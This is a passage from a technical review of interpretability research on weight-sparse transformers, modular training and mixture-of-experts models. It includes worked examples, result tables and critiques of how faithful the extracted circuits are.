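To see how step 3 works, suppose the query is 1, the key is 10 at the opening mark, and the key is 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then receives 99.9% of the weight, so the output is almost exactly the value at the opening mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. The two neurons and the attention channels involved have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so 32 of them play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues think 41 edges are few enough for someone to work out the circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

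They also checked what the nodes do on the rest of the training text. The channel that carries the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They picked this channel as a good example, and not all the nodes followed such a clear pattern.

### Counting brackets, and a failure predicted in advance

In Python, square brackets enclose a list, and a list can contain other lists. The bracket-counting task is to decide whether the text should continue with one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates how deeply nested the list is and compares the estimate with a threshold:

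1. An opening bracket activates three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. A head in layer 2 combines them into a value that is high at opening brackets. Its query is nearly zero, so every token gets about the same weight and the output is the average over all the tokens so far. This average is the model's estimate of depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the estimate as its query. By default its attention goes to a "sink", a fixed option that contributes nothing. If the estimate is high enough, the attention moves to the tokens instead, and the head's output favours two closing brackets.

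Averaging is an unreliable way to count because the average also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket has a value of 1, other tokens have a value of 0, and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.10 and a flat list with one averages 0.05, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list also averages 0.05, so the model closes it with one bracket instead of two.

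Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then observed it in the full, unpruned model. As the lists got longer, the depth channel's activation fell and the model began to close nested lists wrongly. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by placing a comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list, which made the model predict two closing brackets.

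These tests are stronger evidence for the circuit than its small size, because they use the full model on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. They don't suggest that sparsity made the model more robust, because dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The shared failure is weak evidence that dense models count brackets in a similar way, but they could fail for other reasons.

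The bracket diagram is less complete than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges, because these mostly amplified signals already in the circuit. To compensate, they rescaled two activations by hand. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, though they judged it harmless here.

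The third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the set or string. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues consider this circuit only partly untangled. In the more complex tasks, many concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

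### Does a circuit describe what the full model does?

A circuit may be able to perform a task even if the model normally uses a different part to perform it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully exclude this possibility. Causal scrubbing is a stricter standard. If an explanation gives two activations the same meaning, swapping them should make no difference. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing that node's activation with one from any other text should make no difference either.

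Their circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks. In early tests, the second requirement was much harder to meet than the one they used, which they tested by replacing activations with a fixed average. They argue that using averages is still reasonable because it puts the model into unusual states, which should usually make a circuit look worse than it is.

Drori tested this more closely in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in February. Drori trained four two-layer models, one dense and three weight-sparse, on simple English stories and extracted circuits for three tasks. The first was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The second was to complete a sentence such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person named. The third was to end a sentence with a full stop or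 a question mark.

Drori mostly replicated the main result. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at a given loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges. This makes the replication more informative, because counting edges automatically favours sparse models, as it did with Zhang's pruned networks.

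However, small circuits were easy to find even for a task the model had never learned. Drori changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, but the difference is too small for a small circuit to be convincing evidence on its own.

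Some parts also behaved differently after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last word to the name. The pruned model had no queries or keys left, so the same head gave every word equal weight. It still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names, a method that Drori says was not available to the full model. In another circuit, a node that was active on male names in the full model was active on female names after pruning. A third node distinguished questions from statements, but only in the pruned model.

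The clearest mismatch appeared on the second task. All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers only if both people have the same gender. On such sentences the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, compared with 89% on sentences with one male and one female name, so it could not have been relying on the wrong rule.

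Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun near-zero probability on the same-gender sentences. These circuits had the wrong rule, so anyone who read one would have understood it but drawn a false conclusion about the model.

Part of the explanation may be a normalisation step that divides activations by their overall size. Suppose 50 nodes in the full model each push slightly towards the right answer, and pruning keeps five of them. The total activation is now smaller, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining five have a larger effect. When Drori froze the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. Freezing it made circuits generalise better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in a smaller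 one, so normalisation cannot be the only problem. Gao and colleagues' models have a similar normalisation step, so pruning could have the same effect in them.

It is unclear how far the critique applies to the original circuits. Drori set the activations of removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages because this gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks averages might have been more faithful, although they required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. A commenter on the essay reported that zeros generally gave larger circuits in their own experiments.

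Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. But the sixteenfold reduction in circuit size was measured with that kind of pruning, and Drori recommends checking whether it holds up under a more faithful method. Another commenter proposed such a method, in which the algorithm chooses which nodes to keep and an adversary then switches off whichever combination of the other nodes does the most damage. A circuit that works only because its removed parts happen to cancel out would fail this test. The critique applies less to the bracket-counting result, because its predictions held in the unpruned model.

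### Reading one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to study single weights instead of extracting a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can specify when a single weight matters, across all the text on which a model was trained. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs of four models. The two sparse models were a code model from Gao and colleagues, with about 99% of its weights at zero, and a story model from Drori, with about 98%. The two dense models were another story model from Drori and Pythia-70m, a small model trained on general text.

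For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They showed these passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions in the form of short computer programs. One program, for instance, returned "true" if the current word was "import" or "from". The test of a description uses four measurements of the loss: L₀ for the intact model, L₁ with the weight removed everywhere, L₂ with the weight present only where the description is true, and L₃ with the weight present only where it is false. From these they calculated

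recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₃ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 100 units. If the weight is kept only at "import" and "from", the loss is 10 units above normal, so the recovery is 0.90. If the weight is kept everywhere except at those words, the loss is 95 units above normal, so the inverse is 0.05. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is 0.90. A weight counted as interpretable if its best description scored at least 0.75 and was true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes descriptions so broad that they would fit any weight.

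A description could by chance fit the passages it was based on, so the researchers tested each description on new text. A stricter version of the test used ten separate samples of new text and required the average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Interpretable on new text | Interpretable under the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
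| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The range of 12–31% for sparse models in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's abstract does not match these detailed results. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which is consistent with the middle column. The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation.

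The gap between sparse and dense models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models ranked in the same order every time. Weights in sparse models tend to have larger effects, which makes them easier to describe, but the sparse models also had higher rates when the comparison was limited to weights with effects of similar size. The models differ in more than sparsity, however. For example, Drori's dense model has only 128 residual channels, while the sparse ones have at least 1,024.

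Examining single weights can reveal detail that a description of the whole neuron misses. One neuron in the code model appears simply to detect numbers, but the descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other categories. In the sparse story model, some inputs to a neuron that responds to verbs of speech raise its activation for "said" and "whispered", while others lower it for "thought" and "believed".

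The method was also applied to a weight in the string-closing circuit that discourages the model from predicting a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. Descriptions that considered only the current token failed badly, with a best score of −0.98. Allowing them to look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Such descriptions would still fail for weights that depend on meaning or on distant text, so the method probably misses some weights that have a simple explanation.

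However, the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does or how it works with other weights. Most of the nonzero weights had no description that passed, even in the sparse code model. The new text came from the same source as the old, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test whether the descriptions hold up under distribution shift.

### Larger models and other kinds of sparsity

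Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge.

A later experiment reached about that size, but on a much narrower subject. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of short logical proofs. The models ranged from dense to 90% sparse, and the sparsest had about 42 million nonzero weights. Some proofs needed one logical rule and others combined several.

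Whether two models seemed to share a circuit depended largely on the method of comparison. The connections in the circuits of a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. The attention heads seemed to overlap far more, but much of this came from how the method broke ties between heads with equal scores. The overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Similar-looking circuits are therefore not enough to show that a dense model and a sparse one share a mechanism.

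One of Sheng and Fu's results was more encouraging for sparse models. They identified the nodes that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Disabling these nodes in a sparse model lowered its accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on its accuracy on single-rule proofs, so the circuits had correctly identified parts with a specific function in the full model.

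Compact circuits may not require sparse weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead limits how many units in each MLP of a language model can be active at once. It reports that the model's neurons were highly monosemantic according to automated descriptions, and that small, readable circuits could be extracted. It also reports that a moderate increase in width made up for the ability lost to extreme sparsity, which could make such models easier to scale.

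In the Alignment Forum post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao says the longer-term aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked in reply how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. In the paper, Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. They also allow that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

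## Does dividing a network into modules make it easier to read?

Dividing a network into modules makes very small networks easier to read and can make circuits smaller, but the modules do not reliably have separate functions. Researchers can use the weights alone to measure how separate the modules' wiring is, and they can train a network to increase this separation. Separate wiring does not guarantee that each module carries out an identifiable part of the task, which is harder to test.

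### Looking for modules in ordinary networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in networks that nobody had designed to have them. They treated each network as a graph in which the units are points and the strength of a link is the absolute size of the weight. They then divided the units into k groups, aiming for a low value of the normalised cut:

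n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the link strengths at each of its units. Finding the best division would take far too long, so spectral clustering approximates it. It gives each unit k coordinates, chosen so that strongly linked units tend to be close together, and then groups nearby units.

The n-cut divided by k is roughly the share of connection weight that crosses between groups. Suppose four units feed four others, and the units are split into two groups, each with two units from each layer. Weights are 0.6 within a group and 0.2 between groups. Each group has four internal links, which count twice because both ends are in the group, and eight links to the other group. Its volume is 2 × 4 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.2 = 6.4, of which 1.6, or 25%, comes from links to the other group.

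Random variation in the weights alone can make some divisions better than others, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. They pruned ten small classifiers of handwritten digits to 90% sparsity and divided each into four groups. On average, 50% of the weight crossed between groups, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. Seven of the ten networks were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, the average fell to 46%, and all ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies.

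The effect is fairly consistent but small. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The effect also varied by network. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet were all more clusterable than nearly all their shuffled copies. A mid-sized classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, usually was not, unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning.

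Clusters seem to form as a network learns, but they need not correspond to meaningful subtasks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes an experiment in which ten networks memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. After pruning, all ten were significantly clusterable, while most networks that failed to learn such labels were not. Random labels can't be sensibly divided into subtasks, so clusters in the weights are weak evidence that a network has divided its task in a meaningful way.

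Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters had a function. They switched off a cluster's units in one layer and measured how much the network's performance fell. They also measured whether those units responded to the same features of the input. They compared the results with those for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. More clusters were unusually important than chance would predict, but clusters were not always more important on average. A cluster's units were reliably more alike than a random group's in the features they responded to, but not in the class labels they were associated with. This fits Zhang's later finding that pruning vision transformers made their weights easier to divide without making the circuits for different classes more separate.

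Filan and colleagues also tried to create clusters by adding a penalty related to the n-cut. In small digit classifiers divided into 12 groups, the penalty reduced the share of weight crossing between groups from 59% to 46% after pruning, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Another method, which needed less computation, strengthened the starting weights inside randomly chosen groups and weakened those between them. This did not reduce accuracy, but it worked much less well in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, than in plain ones.

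### Giving each unit a place

Brain-inspired modular training encourages modules by penalizing long connections. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out that the units in an ordinary layer have no location. Two units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the network's output or the usual penalties on its weights. In a brain, by contrast, a longer connection uses more energy and takes up more space.

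Liu and colleagues therefore placed the units of each layer in a row, stacked the rows, and trained the network to minimise

L + λ Σ (A|x − x′| + y)|w|

where L is the ordinary loss, x and x′ are the horizontal positions of the two units that a weight w connects, y is the distance between rows, and A sets how much horizontal distance counts. A smaller term penalises the biases, the constants that units add to their sums. With A = 0, the formula becomes an ordinary L1 penalty. With A = 2 and y = 0.5, a weight of 0.3 between units at positions 0.1 and 0.2 costs 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The same weight between positions 0.1 and 0.9 costs 0.63, three times as much.

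Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections that the network already relies on. About every 200 steps, the algorithm therefore takes the units with the largest total weights and checks whether swapping each with another unit in the same layer would reduce the penalty. If so, it makes the swap that reduces the penalty most. This shortens the connections without changing the function the network computes.

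The results are easiest to see on formulas whose structure is known. One network was trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from the same four inputs, and it split into two separate parts, one for each formula. In another, trained to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), all the information passed through a single unit whose activation closely tracked the quantity under the root. Someone who did not know the formulas could have learned something about them from the wiring diagrams.

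The loss of accuracy varied by task. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error on the pair of independent formulas rose by about a quarter, while the error on the square-root formula rose about elevenfold but remained small.

Modules that look separate in a diagram may still depend on each other. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. It formed three parallel modules and answered every question correctly. Removing one module cut accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which one. They compare this arrangement to majority voting, but in a simple vote among three accurate voters, removing one would not change the result. The modules must combine their outputs more closely than that, so studying one module alone would not explain the network's answers.

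The diagrams also depend on chance. Changing the starting weights by amounts of about one millionth produced noticeably different wiring in the later layers, although the overall shape was similar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small problems whose networks are easy to draw, and that the method may not work at larger scales.

### Does the layout help an automated search?

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether the method helps when an algorithm, rather than a person, looks for circuits. Nainani trained digit classifiers in five ways and searched each for a circuit that detects circles and another that detects straight lines. For circles, the algorithm gave the network a picture of a 3 and replaced one unit's activation with that unit's activation for an 8. If this moved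 the output closer to the output for an 8, the unit was a candidate for the circuit.

The table shows how much the circuit's outputs differ from the full network's (lower is better) and the share of connections missing from the circle circuit.

| Training | Difference, circles | Difference, lines | Connections missing, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86% |
| L1 penalty | 2.34 | 1.38 | 96% |
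| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 96% |
| L1 with distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 98% |
| L1 with distance and swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 99% |

The full method gave the best result on both tasks, but most of the improvement over a dense network came from the L1 penalty alone. On straight lines, the full method and plain L1 differed by only 0.05, well within the margin of error of about 0.3 on each figure. The evidence that location helps beyond sparsity therefore comes mainly from the circle task in one small type of network. The search was only about 2% faster than in the dense network, and swapping units raised the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower.

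Later work has applied spatial constraints in other settings. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions from rewards. It also adds methods for finding the modules and working out what they do, so people no longer have to spot them in a picture. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) used simulated evolution to design recurrent networks, whose units feed back into each other. The search kept the overall modular layout fixed and looked for the lowest wiring cost consistent with it. This supports the link between wiring cost and modules, but the paper concerns performance and cost, not whether people can understand the resulting networks.

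### Choosing the modules in advance

A simpler method is to choose the groups before training and penalise connections between them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, define the clusterability of a layer as the share of its squared weight that lies inside clusters:

C = (sum of w² inside clusters) / (sum of all w²)

They then train the network to minimise L − λC, so that a higher C lowers the total. In the earlier example, with two clusters, the weights form a grid of four blocks:

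| | To cluster 1 | To cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From cluster 1 | four weights of 0.6 | four weights of 0.2 |
| From cluster 2 | four weights of 0.2 | four weights of 0.6 |

The eight weights inside clusters contribute 8 × 0.36 = 2.88 and the eight between clusters contribute 8 × 0.04 = 0.32, so C = 2.88/3.20 = 0.90. If all the weights were the same size, C would be 0.50 here, and 1/k for k equal clusters.

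Ordinary networks scored close to that baseline. With two clusters, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 0.60. With four, the small language model Pythia-70m scored 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance, but two more epochs of training with the new loss raised its score to 0.97. Golechha and colleagues formed the clusters by cutting each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring units. Starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave no lasting benefit, presumably because training could rearrange the network to fit almost any division.

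Clusters can communicate a good deal even when C is high, because C squares the weights and so small ones count for very little. In the example, C is 0.90 although 25% of the absolute weight is between clusters. Something similar could be true of Pythia-70m. With four clusters, three quarters of the possible connections are between clusters. If all the weights within clusters were one size and all those between clusters were another, a C of 0.97 would still leave about a quarter of the absolute weight between clusters.

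Modular training made circuits smaller. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the circuits for each class had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The penalty pushes most connections between clusters towards zero, so some of this difference may just reflect the network having fewer connections overall, as with Zhang's pruned networks.

Golechha and colleagues also argue that modularity limits superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions for storing features grows exponentially with a layer's width, so four narrow clusters have far fewer in total than one wide layer. But the task still requires the same number of features. Nainani raises the opposite concern, that modular training might leave so few units that all of them become polysemantic. Neither argument establishes what happens in trained networks.

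### What changed between versions

The claim about specialisation did not last. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), an earlier paper that used a similar loss, reported that clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. The first version of the 2025 paper similarly reported that the network could still recognise certain classes with only one cluster switched on, and often could not with that cluster switched off. For instance, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks.

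Such results show specialisation only if an ordinary network divided in the same way does worse on the same test. The last version of the paper was renamed *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity*, dropping the earlier title's claim that modularity aids interpretability. It concludes that modular training produced smaller circuits but no more task specialisation than ordinary training.

The GPT-2 results show how easy it is to mistake redundancy for specialisation. Golechha and colleagues divided parts of the model into four clusters and tested each cluster with the other three switched off. In the main text, they report that most inputs to the modular model needed only one or two clusters, which would suggest specialisation. In an appendix, however, they describe the same counts as the number of clusters that failed when working alone. On that reading, three of the four clusters could each give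 the right answer alone for many inputs, so they had not divided the work between them.

### Separate wiring and separate functions

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured how separate the wiring of two networks must be to produce separate functions. They connected two recurrent networks of 100 units each and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The combined network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

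They varied p, the share of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction that the network could use. A standard measure of modularity in the wiring is then

Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which is 0 when every connection exists and approaches 0.5 when none do. To measure specialisation, they used three tests:

- They passed each half's output through five units and retrained only the final connections to name one of the digits. A specialised half should do this well for its own digit and badly for the other.
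- They searched for the 5% of weights that could best recognise one digit and counted how many were in each half.
- They checked how similar a half's activity remained when its own digit stayed the same and the other changed.

Specialisation increased in all three tests as the connections became fewer. In the retraining and activity tests, it increased only when p was below about 1%, or fewer than 100 connections in each direction. In the weight test, it began to rise earlier but did not increase substantially until p was below about 11%. With 18% of the connections, Q is 0.35 out of a possible 0.5, yet the halves could have little or no specialisation.

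This may explain why the clusters in modular language models did not specialise. The remaining connections between clusters may be weak, but even a few can carry enough information for several clusters to contribute to the same function. Béna and Goodman suggest that designers who want separate functions should either restrict communication very severely or use some other method to encourage specialisation. The router in a mixture of experts is one such method.

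Networks can also have separate functions without the units for each function being grouped together in the layout. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, many with shared subtasks, and grouped units by which tasks made their activity vary most. With an L1 penalty or no penalty, these groups were scattered at random over the 20-by-20 grid of units. With the distance penalty and swaps, units in the same group tended to be neighbours, far more than in 10,000 random rearrangements.

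The scattering in the other networks is unsurprising, because nothing in their training depended on location. It is more informative that shortening connections brought units with similar functions together. A network can therefore develop separation in its wiring and its functions together, at least when the tasks contain subtasks it can reuse.

For larger models, removing a proposed module is a more direct test than inspecting the connections. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) switches off each group of attention heads that tend to be active together and compares the damage with that from switching off random groups of the same size. In the language model Pythia 1B, removing one group did more damage than removing random groups by only about two standard deviations when measured by loss, but by more than 50 standard deviations when measured by the score of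 the correct token. In a mixture of experts, removing a proposed group had a large effect on the loss, but in the opposite direction from that expected of a working circuit.

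## Are mixture-of-experts models easier to interpret?

Individual neurons seem easier to interpret in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models, but whole experts rarely specialise in a single recognisable subject. The main evidence about neurons comes from a comparison whose setup favoured the mixtures, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Some newer designs make other parts of a mixture easier to interpret, in one case with clearly worse predictions.

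### How a router chooses experts

In a language model, the N experts of a mixture are small MLPs that replace the single MLP in some or all of the layers. The router is usually a single matrix R. For a token whose residual stream is x, the router computes one score per expert, s = Rx. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

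The sum runs over the K chosen experts, and every other expert has a weight of zero. Each chosen expert then computes its neurons' activations hᵢ from one matrix and its output Eᵢ from another, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs:

hᵢ = σ(Aᵢx)

Eᵢ(x) = Bᵢhᵢ

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and K is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do not run.

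Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP. Its hidden layer contains the neurons of all the experts, each multiplied by its expert's routing weight, and joining the experts' output matrices Bᵢ into one large matrix gives the same output y. A mixture of experts is therefore a form of activation sparsity in which the zeros come in blocks, one for each expert that isn't chosen. Every neuron inside a chosen expert can still be active.

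### Why running few experts might reduce superposition

In a dense layer, any two features that share units can interfere with each other. In a mixture-of-experts layer that runs one expert per token, features assigned to different experts cannot interfere. With 100 features, a dense layer has 4,950 pairs that might interfere, while ten experts with ten features each have 450. A mixture also uses less compute for a neuron dedicated to a rare feature, because it computes that neuron only when the neuron's expert runs, while a dense layer computes it on every token.

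Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea by extending the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Their networks had to squeeze 100 made-up features into 20 dimensions and recover them. The dense network used all 20 dimensions together, and the mixtures divided them equally among 4, 10 or 20 experts. To measure superposition, they calculated the number of features per dimension:

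(1/K) Σₑ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

Wᵉ contains the vectors that represent the features in expert e, m is the number of dimensions in each expert, and pₑ measures how much the router uses expert e. A fully represented feature has a vector of length 1, so ‖Wᵉ‖² is roughly the number of features the expert represents.

The dense network had the most features per dimension, while the mixtures tended to stay near one. Features per dimension also fell as the number of experts rose, but this trend is less certain because the formula divides by K, the number of experts running at a time. K was 1, 2 and 5 in the three mixtures. Chaudhari and colleagues define pₑ as an average routing weight, and such weights already add up to 1, so dividing by K would lower the result even if nothing else changed. This does not affect the comparison between the dense network and the mixture of four experts, because K is 1.

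The dense network also recovered the features more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This is expected if superposition is useful, since a network that avoids it has to leave some features out. Even with routing, 461 of 1,000 experts in a larger toy experiment with ordinary random starting weights represented no feature free of superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues caution that real transformers have far more complicated features and routing.

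### Are the neurons inside experts clearer?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six mixtures with six dense models on 58 concepts, such as verbs, numerators in mathematical formulas, and loops in computer code. Their method, k-sparse probing, asks how many neurons one needs to detect a concept. For each neuron j, they calculated how much its average activation differs between tokens with the concept and tokens without it:

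aⱼ = |E[hⱼ | concept] − E[hⱼ | no concept]|

They then took the k neurons with the largest differences, for values of k from 1 to 64, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of the concept's tokens that it detects):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a concept has its own neuron, the score should already be high when k is 1. If the concept is spread over many neurons, the score should start low and rise with k.

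The mixtures scored higher in all four concept categories, and the gap was widest when k was 1. A single neuron in an expert often gave a nearly perfect score. Mixtures that ran a smaller share of their experts tended to do better. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8. Having more parameters does not seem to explain the mixtures' advantage over dense models, because the mixture OLMoE-1B-7B beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses about seven times as many parameters on each token.

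However, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. Suppose a text contains 1,000 verbs, the router sends 100 of them to one expert, and a neuron there detects 95. Its recall is 95% on the expert's own tokens but 9.5% on the whole text. A neuron in a dense model is tested on all 1,000 verbs. Routing can also make the classification easier. The original samples contained equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but an expert might receive mostly tokens with it. If 90% of its tokens are verbs, a classifier that labels every token a verb has an F1 of 0.95.

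Testing a neuron only on tokens routed to its expert can reasonably be defended, because the neuron has no effect when its expert is not running. On this view, the router makes neurons easier to interpret by excluding inputs that would make their meaning less clear. But the test then measures the router and the neuron together, and does not show that training gave the experts cleaner neurons.

Choosing the best expert is harder to defend. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the layer with the best score, and in mixtures they scored each layer by its best expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, which gives 6,144 candidates, while the dense Qwen3-4B has only its 36 layers. The best of 6,144 noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of 36, even if the typical expert is no better than the typical dense layer. The scores are probably noisy, since an expert that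 receives one sixteenth of 5,000 tokens has only about 80 left for testing. The same problem affects the trend with sparser routing, because Mixtral has only 256 experts to choose from.

The study therefore shows that mixture-of-experts models contain some very clear neurons for these concepts, which is useful to anyone looking for one. It is weaker evidence that a randomly chosen neuron would be clearer than one in a dense model. A fairer test would search the same number of neuron groups in both kinds of model, choose the best group on one set of text, and score it on another.

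### Making experts sparser or smaller

Ordinary experts have dense activations, and their routers are trained only to predict text well. Yang and colleagues changed both in MoE-X. Its experts use ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166 in a version that ran two experts of 2,048 neurons each.

The router in MoE-X favours the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Computing every expert's activations to find out would defeat the purpose of a mixture, so the router estimates them. It treats the weights leading from each input i to an expert's neurons as random draws with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. A neuron's total input then has mean Σμᵢxᵢ and variance Σσᵢ²xᵢ², and the expected share of active neurons is

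Φ(Σμᵢxᵢ / √(Σσᵢ²xᵢ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the ratio is 0, about half the neurons should be active, and if it is −1, about 16%. The router's estimates closely tracked the number of active neurons.

Yang and colleagues trained models on records of chess games because the board position shows what a neuron ought to represent. One of their two scores measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, averaged over the properties. The other measures how well one can reconstruct the board from the neurons.

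| Model | Best single neuron | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture with sparsity-aware routing | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Mixture with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of MoE-X's improvement over a standard mixture came from the ReLU and appeared only in reconstruction. The new router added about 0.01 to each score. The gap between dense models and mixtures is again partly due to a larger search, which covered 16,384 neurons in the mixtures and 4,096 in the dense models. The changes did not consistently worsen perplexity on ordinary web text. MoE-X's perplexity was slightly higher than a standard mixture's at the smaller of two sizes (19.4 against 18.4) and slightly lower at the larger one (14.8 against 15.4).

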